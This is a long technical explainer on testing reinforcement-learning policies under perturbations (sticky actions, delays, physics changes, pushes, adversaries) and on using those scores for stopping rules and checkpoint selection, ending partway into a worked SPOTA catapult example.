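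| Sticky actions | The last action sometimes repeats | Randomness lasts all game, and results are reproducible | The agent loses some control |

Random starts do not prevent memorisation because everything after the start is still predictable. Starting with 0 to 30 no-ops gives at most 31 different games. An agent can learn one sequence for each and use the first few frames to work out which game it is in. It can also exploit a bug that needs perfectly timed button presses, as in Q*bert. With a sticky-action probability of 0.25, a memorised sequence that changes action 20 times runs exactly on schedule with probability 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

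Q*bert also shows why the form of randomness matters. The player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. Under sticky actions, an agent can choose "do nothing" just before it lands near the edge, and the earlier jump command will probably not continue for long. Under a fixed random delay, the old command continues until the delay ends, whatever the agent does. Random replacement can make the agent jump at any moment.

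Castro and colleagues later measured the effect of sticky actions on DQN and on Rainbow, a stronger successor. Scores usually fell, although Rainbow's seemed to rise in Space Invaders. Rainbow still beat DQN. The ranking was less stable in a wider comparison. In Seaquest, the algorithm C51 was far ahead under the originally published settings, but another, IQN, led under the framework's default settings. The defaults include sticky actions, but they also change the exploration rate and when a game ends, so sticky actions may not be why the ranking changed.

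Sticky actions are probably a mild test for a walking robot that sends 50 commands a second, because consecutive commands in a smooth gait are similar and repeating one changes little. They disrupt a policy more when its commands jump between extremes.

### Delays

A delay of d steps makes the robot execute the command from d steps earlier, u_t = a_(t−d), or gives the policy an equally old observation. Delays expose policies that rely on instant corrections. When Chen and colleagues delayed the hopper's actions by one or two 8-millisecond steps, it lost about two-thirds of its score because it fell over. In their test on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, the two policies with the highest returns survived only about a quarter of the rollouts with delayed actions.

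Tests with a constant delay can miss problems that an irregular delay reveals, because a policy may learn to act a fixed time ahead. Chen and colleagues therefore also vary how long the robot holds each command.

### Starting states

The tester can vary the starting state s₀ by drawing it from a wider distribution or by shifting the distribution's centre, for instance by starting a walking robot in a crouch. New draws from the training distribution test whether the policy has memorised particular starts. Shifting the centre also tests whether the policy can recover from positions it has rarely visited.

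The test reveals little about how a policy handles disturbances later in the rollout. A walker that steadies itself within a second spends most of a 20-second rollout in its usual gait, so an average over the whole rollout hides small differences in recovery. Scores also depend on the starting state, so every checkpoint should be tested from the same set of starts. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it starts late in the game.

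### Mass, friction and other physics

Tests that perturb physics usually multiply a simulator parameter by a factor. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* scales body mass this way because the robots' masses differ widely. For wide ranges, Chen and colleagues draw the logarithm of the factor uniformly, so halving a value is as likely as doubling it.

For the G1, Chen and colleagues placed the test values outside the ranges used for domain randomisation:

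| Property | Training range | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Ground friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mass of body parts | 0.7 to 1.3 times normal | 1.5 times |
| Centre of mass | Up to 10 cm from normal | 15 cm |
| Random torque error | Up to 10% of the limit | 20% |
| Action delay | 20 to 60 ms | 80 ms |

Such tests expose policies that fit one body or one floor too closely, but they miss effects that no available parameter controls. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) found this with a full-sized humanoid called TOCABI. They trained one group of policies with domain randomisation, varying friction and mass by up to 40%. They trained a second group with random forces at the joints, and a third with joint forces that a randomly generated neural network computed from the robot's state.

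When the researchers widened the randomised ranges by 10%, the domain-randomised policies' success rate dropped only from 94.1% to 89.5%. The researchers then added joint springs, which training had not included. Against a target speed of 0.8 metres per second, these policies averaged 0.42 without the springs and 0.00 with them. On soft, uneven ground with altered feet, the policy from each of the three training runs fell within six seconds.

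The ranking of the methods also depended on the test. On the widened ranges, the policies trained with random joint forces succeeded 77.9% of the time, less often than the domain-randomised ones. On the soft ground they did better than the domain-randomised policies, with one of the three never falling and another lasting 52 seconds. The policies trained with state-dependent forces did best in both tests.

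Part of this difference may come from the simulators. Cha and colleagues ran the widened-range test in the training simulator but tested the springs and soft ground in another, where the domain-randomised policies already walked slowly under normal conditions. Even so, the first test alone would have made the domain-randomised policies look far better than they were.

### Observation noise

Observation noise changes the policy's input, o_t = s_t + ε_t, but not the physical state. It exposes policies that react strongly to small changes in their input. Zhao and colleagues found that their walkers were more sensitive to observation noise than to action noise or random changes in the physics.

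A single noise level is hard to interpret when the inputs have different units. An error of 0.1 may be large for a joint angle in radians and negligible for a joint speed in radians per second. Chen and colleagues solve this by setting each input's noise to a fraction of its normal spread, usually 10%.

Noise that changes at every step can again make the task too easy, because a policy with memory can average it out. An offset held for the whole rollout tests how the policy handles poor calibration. Neither represents a missing sensor or a misleading camera image. For robot arms, changes in lighting, layout and instruction wording form a large, separate group of tests.

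### Pushes

A push tests recovery, which small random errors may never require. Chen and colleagues push the hopper's torso with 60 newtons for 12 steps out of every 250, in a random direction each time. Other tests change the robot's velocity directly. Cha and colleagues do this in training, giving TOCABI sudden velocities of up to 0.5 metres per second.

Force alone is a poor measure of a push, because its duration matters too. The useful quantity is the impulse:

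force × duration = mass × change in velocity

The hopper's push lasts 96 milliseconds, so its impulse is about 5.8 newton-seconds. Changing the 100-kilogram TOCABI's velocity by 0.5 metres per second takes an impulse of about 50 newton-seconds.

The timing of a push also matters, because a robot can withstand a harder push with both feet on the ground than in mid-step. Pushes at regular intervals may keep hitting the same part of the gait. Starting each push at a random time avoids this. Brief pushes do not test how a policy copes with a steady load, such as wind or a heavy backpack.

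### Trained adversaries

Random disturbances rarely find a policy's weakest moment. An *adversary* is an algorithm that looks for it. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider an adversary that alters observations. It chooses errors ε₀, ε₁, … to minimise

E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

while keeping √(‖ε₀‖² + ‖ε₁‖² + …) within a budget B. It can spend the budget wherever it does the most damage. In Pong, that is when the ball approaches the agent's paddle. Other adversaries apply forces. In one training method in Chen and colleagues' library, a second policy learns to push the hopper's foot with up to 5 newtons at the worst times.

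Testing checkpoints this way takes a lot of compute because each one has different weaknesses and needs its own adversary. An adversary's training can also fail, which may make a checkpoint look more robust than it is, so every adversary should get the same amount of training and several attempts. Even then, the result is only an upper limit on the worst-case return, since a better adversary might lower the return further.

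A mathematical guarantee gives a lower limit instead. Earlier methods tried to prove that an attack could not change any of the policy's actions, and such a proof becomes useless if even one action changes. Kumar and colleagues guarantee the total reward directly. Their method adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the policy's observations. If this noisy policy reaches a given score with probability p when nobody attacks it, then under any attack within budget B the probability is at least

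Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.95 and B = σ, the guarantee is 74%. In Pong and CartPole, the guaranteed average scores were higher than those of undefended agents under an actual attack. The guarantee covers only changed observations, however, and it applies to the policy with the added noise, which may perform worse than the original checkpoint.

### Recent perturbation suites

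Several recent benchmarks collect these tests. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) covers the widest range of tasks, and *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) uses a suite small enough to run on every checkpoint.

| Suite | What it tests | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| *Robust Gymnasium* | Over 60 robot and control tasks | Disturbed observations, actions, rewards and environments |
| *RobustVLA* | Vision-language-action models on a set of manipulation tasks | Five changes to observations and three levels of action noise |
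| *The Informational Cost of Agency* | 21 agents | Action noise of 1, 3 and 4%; observation noise of 1 and 3%; forces of 5 and 10 newtons; gravity at 110% |
| Chen and colleagues | 23 algorithms, from simple control tasks to a humanoid | 273 settings covering physics, sensors, actions, delays and changed scenes |

A method's robustness to one family of perturbations is a poor predictor of its robustness to the others. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) combines a review of published benchmark results with new experiments in simple grid worlds. The methods ranked differently depending on which part of the task was disturbed, and none was best in every case.

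Chen and colleagues tested more algorithms and also found that a method's intended use did not reliably predict where it did best. For example, one method designed to resist altered observations also led the tests with altered actions, although it had trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for most of the similar methods. Combining several disturbances hurt performance more than any one alone, and two of the strongest methods fell below half of their nominal scores. Testing disturbances separately can therefore overstate how well a policy will cope when the floor is slippery and the motors are also slow.

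Chen and colleagues tested only the final checkpoint for almost every method, so these rankings do not show which disturbances best distinguish an early checkpoint from a late one in the same run.

### Combining the results into one score

Choosing a checkpoint requires a single number, and there are several ways to calculate it from the scores J₁ to J_N under N conditions:

- **Mean:** the sum of the scores divided by N.
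- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Mean of the worst quarter:** the average of the lowest N/4 scores.
- **Area under the curve:** the area under a plot of score against severity, often divided by the range of severities.

The choice can decide which checkpoint wins. In this invented example, an engineer tests two checkpoints with sideways pushes of eight strengths.

| Push (newton-seconds) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
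|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 80 | 79 | 78 | 76 | 72 | 66 | 54 | 40 |
| Late checkpoint | 96 | 95 | 93 | 90 | 80 | 62 | 40 | 12 |

| Robustness score | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68.1 | 71.0 | Late |
| Worst case | 40 | 12 | Early |
| Mean of the worst quarter | 47 | 26 | Early |
| Area, divided by range | 63.3 | 60.1 | Early |

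The late checkpoint does better on the mean because half of the tests use gentle pushes of 4 newton-seconds or less. The area gives more weight to the strong pushes because they are more widely spaced. If the strengths were evenly spaced, the area as Zhao and colleagues calculate it would be the mean multiplied by a constant, so the two measures would always rank checkpoints in the same order.

The mean score makes sense when the test conditions occur about as often as they will in use. The worst-case score is better when a single failure is unacceptable, but one extreme condition can then determine the whole score. If two checkpoints both fail completely under that condition, the worst-case score can't distinguish them.

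The worst case is also sensitive to chance. Suppose a checkpoint's true score is 70 under all eight conditions, and each measurement has a standard error of 5. The lowest of the eight measured scores will average about 63. The mean of the worst quarter is also biased low, at about 64, but it varies less because it averages two results. More rollouts per condition reduce both the bias and the variation.

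Uneven numbers of tests create a hidden weighting. With ten friction settings and one delay setting, a plain mean is mostly a friction score. Chen and colleagues avoid this by averaging the settings for each physical factor first, then the factors within a task, and finally the tasks. Before combining tasks, they convert returns to a common scale:

S = 100·(J − J_low) / (J_high − J_low)

The two reference values often come from a random policy and an expert policy. They must be the same for every checkpoint, because rescaling each checkpoint's return by its own nominal return would give a high score to a checkpoint that performs equally badly with and without perturbations.

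Some requirements should be checked separately rather than averaged into a robustness score. In a simulated drawer-opening task, Chen and colleagues compared two policies that both succeeded in 99.6% of rollouts under altered conditions. One kept the strain on the robot's joints within the set limit in 84% of rollouts, and the other never did. An engineer can first reject every checkpoint that breaks such a limit too often, then rank the rest by robustness score.

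## Turning perturbed test scores into a stopping decision

Once every checkpoint has a robustness score, the engineer can plot a held-out curve and use it to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to put on the robot. Each point comes from a limited number of rollouts, so part of every rise and fall is due to chance. The procedure below limits the effect of chance on both decisions.

### The procedure

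1. Before training, write down the validation conditions, the random seeds, the number of rollouts per condition, the formula for the robustness score and the stopping rule. An engineer who settles these after seeing the curve can steer the result towards a favourite checkpoint.
2. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals, with everything needed to resume training from it.
3. Test every checkpoint under the same conditions and from the same seeds. Switch exploration off, unless the deployed policy will also draw its actions at random.
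4. Compute each checkpoint's score and an interval around it.
5. Compare the new score with the best so far, and count a gain only if it is larger than the noise in the comparison. Stop after a set number of checks in a row without such a gain.
6. Make a shortlist of the best few checkpoints, test them again on fresh seeds with more rollouts, and choose the winner from the new scores.
7. Run the winner once under the test conditions and report that result, whatever it is.

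Common software does much less by default, according to a review of several libraries in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026). Stable-Baselines3 returns the last policy unless the user asks for something else. Sample Factory and RL Games return the policy with the best average over recent training episodes, and that average can mix results from several successive policies.

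Echevarrieta and colleagues then trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 training seeds for each. They estimated the true return of every policy from 500 starting states, separate from those used for validation. To account for the time validation takes, they compared the policy selected through validation with the best policy that training could have reached in the same total time. The usual ways of choosing a policy could yield one much worse than the best in the run. The researchers recommend separate validation rollouts with a limit on the time they take. The rollouts in the study used new starting states in an unperturbed simulator, so the results support validation in general but not any particular set of perturbations.

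### How precise a score is

Suppose a checkpoint stays upright in 90 of 100 rollouts on a slippery floor. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of true success rates that fit this result. With p for the measured success rate and n for the number of rollouts, it is

[ p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range here is about 83% to 94%. The simpler formula p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n) breaks down at the extremes. After 100 successes in 100 rollouts it gives a range of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%.

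A robustness score usually combines several conditions. If condition k has weight w_k, success rate p_k and n_k independent rollouts, the standard error of the weighted average is

√( Σ w_k²·p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k )

The worst case and the mean of the worst quarter have no such simple formula. The engineer can instead use a *bootstrap*, which draws rollouts at random, with replacement, from those recorded under each condition, recomputes the score, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recomputed scores gives an approximate interval.

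Comparing two checkpoints takes more rollouts than measuring one, because both scores are noisy. An engineer needs about 900 independent rollouts of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in score from 80% to 85%. This takes little compute for a small walking policy. At 50 steps a second, 900 rollouts of 20 seconds come to 900,000 steps, compared with 295 million for the training run with six checkpoints. The same test can take a lot of compute if the policy processes camera images with a large network.

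### Why the best score is too high

Suppose twenty checkpoints all truly succeed 80% of the time, and each gets 50 rollouts. By chance, the best of the twenty will score about 90% on average. An engineer who reports that score will overstate the policy's success rate by about ten points, even though each individual test was unbiased.

| Rollouts per checkpoint | 95% interval around a measured 90% | Average best score of 20 checkpoints that are all truly at 80% |
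|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% | 95% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 90% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 87% |
| 500 | 87% to 92% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 82% |

Real checkpoints differ, so the winner usually owes its place partly to skill. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two. When there is no error common to all the candidates, the winner's measured score exceeds its true score on average by

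(1 − h²)·σ·κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across checkpoints, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences. The factor κ is the average highest value when one number per checkpoint is drawn from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 for twenty checkpoints. If twenty measured scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and half of their variance comes from true differences, the highest measured score will on average be about 15 points above the mean, but that checkpoint's true score will be only about 7.5 points above it. The engineer can estimate h² as 1 − s²/σ², where s is the standard error of one score.

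This bias affects the reported number more than the choice. If every checkpoint had the same tests, the one with the highest score is still the best guess. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments in general, treats predicting the winner's performance and choosing an option close to the best as separate goals. Re-testing on fresh seeds removes the luck that put a checkpoint on the shortlist. Picking the highest new score brings back a little bias, so the reported figure should come from the final test conditions.

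The rule for selecting a checkpoint and the number of evaluation samples can both change a ranking. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) trained language models with several methods and scored them under different selection rules. Taking each run's best checkpoint, instead of one at a fixed training budget, added an average of 1.98 points for the existing methods and 1.71 for the new ones. That gain is partly real improvement and partly luck. Several methods that were less than a point apart changed order when the rule changed. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a ranking that changed when the evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500.

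### Shared seeds and separate training runs

A seed fixes the starting pose, the friction and the timing of a push. If two checkpoints face the same seeds, an unusually hard start lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them. For n shared seeds, the variance of the difference between average scores is

(s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B) / n

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of single rollouts and r is the correlation between the two checkpoints' results. With equal standard deviations and r = 0.5, sharing seeds halves the variance. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) traces the technique to 1953 and notes that it does not always help. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds the benefit where results on the same seed are positively correlated, as neighbouring checkpoints' results usually are.

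A robot-arm experiment shows how much testing two policies on the same scenes narrows the interval around their difference. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an *action editor*, a network that corrects the commands of a frozen vision-language-action policy trained by imitation. On 800 shared simulated scenes, one editor succeeded in 120 where the frozen policy failed, and failed in 44 where the frozen policy succeeded. The gain was therefore (120 − 44)/800, or 9.5 points, with a 95% interval from 6.6 to 12.5. If the two had been tested on unrelated scenes, the interval would have been about 5.6 to 13.4, and matching the paired interval's width would have taken about 65% more rollouts.

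Two tests with the same seed can still differ. When Huang and colleagues reran one editor checkpoint on 200 of the same scenes, 16 outcomes changed. In a walking test, two robots using the same stream of random numbers may also be pushed at different times, for instance if one falls and restarts. The engineer can avoid this by drawing the whole schedule of pushes before the rollout begins.

These intervals describe one fixed set of weights, so they don't cover variation between training runs. Training again with another seed can give a much better or worse policy. Huang and colleagues trained one version of their editor three times for another set of tasks, and one run scored 11.9 points below the first on tasks held out from the editor's training. More rollouts of the first run's checkpoint could not have revealed this difference. Concluding that 3,000 iterations is the right length for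 future runs requires several training seeds, but someone who only wants to deploy the best available checkpoint can ignore the variation.

### Patience and confidence

A *patience* rule ends training after a set number of checks in a row without improvement. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of supervised learning, defines a version in which any score above the previous best counts as an improvement.

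Random variation then keeps resetting the count. After k checks on a true plateau, the next check has a 1/(k + 1) chance of setting a new record, so twenty equally good checkpoints will set 3.6 records on average, including the first. Step 5 therefore requires a minimum gain, such as half the width of the 95% interval for the difference between the two checkpoints.

The length of the patience matters as well. In this invented run, the minimum gain is 4 points.

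| Iteration | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 4,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness score | 31 | 52 | 66 | 71 | 70 | 72 | 69 | 71 | 83 | 86 |

The last clear gain before the plateau comes at iteration 2,000. With a patience of three checks, training stops at iteration 3,500, before the score jumps to 83, whereas with a patience of five it continues. The reference score should stay at 71 until a checkpoint beats it by more than 4 points. That way, three consecutive 2-point rises count as progress, even though none would count alone.

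Requiring a minimum gain can stop training too early when the tests are small. With 50 independent rollouts per checkpoint and success rates near 80%, the 95% interval for a difference is about ±16 points. A rule that required a 16-point gain would miss a real gain of 10 points and stop a run that was still improving.

*Confidence-based stopping* addresses this by requiring evidence that improvement has ended. The engineer decides what gain would justify more training, say 4 points, and compares the current checkpoint with one from several checks ago. If the interval for the gain runs from −2 to +3, training can stop, but if it runs from −8 to +9, the engineer needs more rollouts. A related rule, SPOTA, stops training when the estimated shortfall from the best achievable return is small enough.

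Intervals can also save rollouts during selection. In *successive elimination*, the engineer runs a few rollouts on every candidate, drops any whose upper limit lies below the leader's lower limit, and spends the remaining rollouts on the others. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried this on 39 training runs with nine checkpoints each. Every checkpoint had an approximate score that took little computation and a verified score that took much more. With 256 verifications per run, elimination chose checkpoints that were on average 1.6 points worse than the best, compared with 1.5 points when the verifications were divided equally. Equal division was also slightly better at the four other budgets. Using the approximate score alone led to choices 12.9 points worse than the best. With only nine candidates, the intervals probably stay too wide for elimination to drop many early,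 so it may do better with hundreds.

### Reverting and keeping the best

A run can also respond to a bad score without ending. Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, return the policy to an earlier checkpoint and continue training from there. Their method alternates 30 training episodes with 20 evaluation episodes. It then compares the 20 new returns with the 20 from each earlier checkpoint and calculates

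ρ = (number of pairs in which the current return is higher) / 400

This is a form of the Mann-Whitney statistic, which depends only on the order of the returns, so one extreme return has little influence. If ρ falls below 0.1 against any earlier checkpoint, training goes back to the checkpoint with the lowest ρ.

With continuous returns, two equally good policies have an average ρ of 0.5, and a value below 0.1 is more than four standard deviations below that average. False alarms are therefore rare, but the rule misses gradual decline. If returns follow a normal distribution, the average return has to fall by about 1.8 standard deviations of single returns before ρ reaches 0.1. Dasagi and colleagues tested the rule on six simulated control tasks. It improved DDPG, an unstable algorithm, on five of them and did not harm TD3, a more stable successor.

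The formula counts ties against the current policy, so it needs a change when the result is only success or failure. Two policies that both succeed 90% of the time would have an average ρ of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the rule would often revert for no reason. Counting each tie as half a win restores the average to 0.5.

Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, leave the current policy alone and store the best checkpoint separately, because TD3's performance swings widely. Late in training, about 30% of TD3's evaluations were followed by a drop of at least half within the next ten. Their algorithm, TD7, holds the current policy fixed for up to 20 episodes and records its lowest return. If that return is higher than the stored checkpoint's lowest, the current policy replaces the checkpoint. A single return below the stored value ends the assessment early, so a poor policy uses few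 episodes.

They compared TD7 with checkpoints, TD7 without checkpoints, and a version that used the average return instead of the lowest. The table gives mean returns over ten training seeds after 5 million steps.

| Task | No checkpoints | Best lowest return | Best average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 18,328 | 18,165 | 18,137 |
| Hopper | 3,851 | 4,075 | 4,061 |
| Two-legged walker | 6,519 | 7,397 | 7,347 |
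| Ant | 10,388 | 10,133 | 9,866 |
| Humanoid | 9,521 | 10,281 | 9,850 |

Only the walker's gain from checkpoints is clearly larger than the uncertainty. Selecting checkpoints by lowest return and by average return gave similar results, so most of the walker's gain comes from keeping a checkpoint rather than from the choice between the two measures.

TD7 also includes a rough correction for selection bias. It evaluates each policy on one episode for the first 750,000 steps, then switches to 20. At the switch, it cuts the stored checkpoint's score by 10%, because a single episode may have overstated its performance. The lowest return is a poor criterion for success-or-failure tasks, since a policy that succeeds 95% of the time completes 20 episodes without a failure only 36% of the time. For those tasks, the lowest per-condition average works better.

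Both methods assess the policy in its training environment. They therefore protect against unstable optimisation but would miss a policy that has specialised in its training floor. An engineer could use perturbed validation scores instead, but with Ctrl-Z, every revert would let the validation conditions influence training, and only the final test conditions would be fully held out.

### The case against stopping early

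Stopping rules come from supervised learning, where the training data stay the same. Dasagi and colleagues point out that a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data, so the data change whenever the policy does. A policy that learns to stand can then begin collecting experience of walking, and its score may jump after a long plateau. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review, notes that scores can oscillate so much that no stable sign of convergence appears. For example, the scores of the agents in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* collapsed for long periods before reaching a new best.

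The usual reply is to train for the whole budget, save every checkpoint and choose afterwards. *Don't stop me now* treats this as the limiting case in which patience is as long as the run. Storage is rarely an obstacle. A walking policy with 10 million parameters takes about 40 megabytes, so 40 copies fit in less than 2 gigabytes, although the optimiser's state adds to that. The extra candidates also do little statistical harm. Increasing the number of checkpoints from 20 to 100 raises κ from 1.87 to 2.51, so selection bias grows by about a third if the noise is the same.

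The main drawback of training longer is that it uses computing time that could go to another training seed or a wider range of training conditions. An engineer who stops a run can still resume it from a saved checkpoint. For small policies in fast simulators, training to the end of the budget is the safer choice. When training takes a lot of computing time, a sensible compromise is to pause the run after a long period without improvement in the score, start a second run, and return to the first if the second reaches a higher score later in training.

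### Choosing among 181 checkpoints

Saving every checkpoint shifts work from training to testing. Huang and colleagues trained an editor for a simulated two-armed robot on four tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, hanging up a mug, moving a playing card and turning a switch. They saved a checkpoint every 10,000 updates between 1.0 and 2.8 million, which gave 181 candidates from one run. Testing each candidate on 100 scenarios per task would have taken 72,400 rollouts. Instead, they narrowed the candidates in stages and reused earlier results where the scenarios overlapped.

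| Stage | Checkpoints | Scenarios for each checkpoint | New rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 181 | 20 with the mug | 3,620 |
| Second screening | 32 | 50 with the mug, 50 with the switch | 2,560 |
| Final | 6 | 100 on each of the four tasks | 1,800 |

The total was 7,980, or 11% of the full cost. *RACE* (2026) aims to rank checkpoints from recorded trajectories with no rollouts at all.

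The screening saved work but must have discarded some good checkpoints by chance, because a score from 20 scenarios has a standard error of about 10 points at a success rate of 75%. It also used only one of the four tasks, so the first stage could eliminate a checkpoint that was average with the mug but excellent with the hammer.

The six finalists were hard to tell apart. Huang and colleagues later tested three of them on 200 scenes per task.

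| Updates (millions) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.73 | 2.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 100 scenarios per task | 86.3% | 88.3% | 88.0% | 89.3% | 89.5% | 88.8% |
| Success, 200 scenes per task | 83.3% | – | 84.1% | – | 83.0% | – |

The checkpoint from 1.73 million updates ranked first in the first comparison and last of the three in the second. Its lower score is not good evidence of selection bias, because the score of the frozen policy without an editor also fell, from 82.0% to 74.6%. The change in ranking is more informative. In the first comparison, each checkpoint had 400 rollouts, which left an uncertainty of about 3 points either way, nearly the whole range between the finalists. The paper used the same scenarios for screening and final ranking, and its intervals for the finalists do not correct for selection.

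On the larger set of scenes, the difference between 1.00 and 1.73 million updates was −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.1 to +2.6. Huang and colleagues conclude that the run had reached a plateau by 1 million updates. Training continued to 2.8 million, so a stopping rule could have cut almost two-thirds of it with no measurable loss on these tasks.

The scenarios had new seeds but came from the same four tasks, with no added perturbation. When Huang and colleagues tried the 1.49-million checkpoint on 12 other tasks, success fell to 25.2%, compared with 71.0% for the frozen policy alone. They could not have detected this drop by running more of the original scenarios.

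### Language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents choose checkpoints in a similar way, but they test on held-out tasks instead of altered physics. In *Credit Where It Matters*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents that solve problems by typing commands into a computer terminal. They set aside 54 to 65 tasks in each setting, chose every method's checkpoint by its success on them, and kept the public benchmark Terminal-Bench for the final report. The choice mattered because the training reward of GRPO, a standard algorithm, rose at first and later declined. Even so, in one setting the selected GRPO checkpoint solved 11.1% of the benchmark tasks, down from 15.3% before reinforcement learning. The validation tasks came from the same pool as the training tasks, which may be why success on them was a poor guide to benchmark performance. The validation set was also small. With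 one attempt at each of 54 tasks, the standard error can reach 7 percentage points. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, draws 100 new examples per category, removes any that appear in the training data, and grades all of a model's checkpoints on the same set.

Testing on held-out tasks takes extra computing time, so Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, score checkpoints from the training logs alone. They rank recent training questions by how little probability the model gave to its own answers, then average the reward on the most uncertain few per cent. They tested this on three mathematics models of about a billion parameters or fewer, not on agents. Across three training sets and four benchmarks, it gave the best or joint best result in 20 of 36 comparisons.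 This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they chose the percentage of questions to average using accuracy on one of the four benchmarks, and another benchmark has only 50 problems, so one more correct answer adds 2 percentage points. Ordinary validation did better in some comparisons, for example scoring 21.5% against 20.3% for one small model. The method takes almost no extra computing time, so it is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but the shortlisted checkpoints still need testing on new tasks.

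## Stopping by an estimated optimality gap

A patience rule ends training when the score stops improving, but a plateau does not show how much better another policy could do. Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment (SPOTA) estimates this shortfall by training other policies on newly sampled simulators and measuring how much they outscore the current policy there. Training ends when the estimated shortfall is small enough. Muratore, Treede and colleagues introduced SPOTA in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment* (2018). Muratore, Gienger and Peters revised it and tried it on two real machines in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

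### The bias and the gap

Suppose domain randomisation draws friction, masses and delays from a fixed distribution. The quantity to maximise is the expected return averaged over the whole distribution:

J(π) = E_c[ J(π, c) ]

Training can only use a sample of n simulators, c₁ to c_n, so the optimiser maximises the sample average instead:

Ĵ_n(π) = [ J(π, c₁) + … + J(π, c_n) ] / n

The *simulation optimisation bias* is the amount by which the best score on a sample exceeds the best score on the whole distribution, averaged over possible samples:

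b_n = E[ max_π Ĵ_n(π) ] − max_π J(π)

This depends on the task and on the number of simulators, but not on any one policy. The *optimality gap* belongs to a particular policy, here the candidate π̂. It is the return that π̂ loses compared with π*, the best policy for the whole distribution:

gap(π̂) = J(π*) − J(π̂)

The optimality gap differs from the generalisation gap, which compares one policy's scores under two sets of conditions. The 2018 paper called the optimality gap "simulation optimisation bias", but the 2019 paper distinguished the two.

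The bias cannot be negative. On any sample, a fixed policy scores at most as much as the best policy for that sample:

Ĵ_n(π) ≤ max_π′ Ĵ_n(π′)

Averaging both sides over all possible samples turns the left side into J(π). The inequality holds for every policy, including π*, so

J(π*) ≤ E[ max_π′ Ĵ_n(π′) ]

and therefore b_n ≥ 0. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function, such as a maximum, is at least as large as the function of the average. The bias is zero only if a single policy can be the best one for practically every sample.

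The bias also never grows as simulators are added. With three simulators, the average score is the same as the average over the three possible pairs:

(J₁ + J₂ + J₃)/3 = [ (J₁ + J₂)/2 + (J₁ + J₃)/2 + (J₂ + J₃)/2 ] / 3

An optimiser working on three simulators must choose one policy for all three pairs of them. It would score at least as well if it could choose a separate policy for each pair. Each pair is a random sample of two simulators, so the best score on three is on average no higher than the best score on two. The same argument applies to n + 1 and n simulators. *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs* (1999) proved both properties for stochastic programs, which are optimisation problems whose objective is an average over random outcomes.

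How fast the bias shrinks depends on the problem. In *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling*, Bayraksan and Morton (2009) give the example of minimising the average of ξ·x, where x lies between −1 and 1 and ξ is a standard normal random variable. Every x gives a true average of zero, but an optimiser that sees n draws of ξ will choose x = 1 or x = −1, depending on the sign of their mean, and will seem to gain about 0.8/√n. They describe the sample as "inside information" that leads to over-optimisation. Halving the bias here takes four times as many draws. Such slow shrinkage can occur when many solutions are equally good, which is probably common among neural-network policies.

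### A catapult on Mars or Venus

Muratore and colleagues illustrate these quantities with a person who is about to be shot straight up by a catapult and wants to fly as low as possible. The person is on Venus with probability 70% and on Mars otherwise, and does not know which. The policy is a single number, the extension θ of the catapult's spring. The height is

h = k·(θ − x)² / (2·m·g)

where m is 1 kg and the other values depend on the planet:

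| | Gravity g (m/s²) | Spring stiffness k (N/m) | Pre-extension x (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3.71 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Venus | 8.87 | 3,000 | 1.5 |

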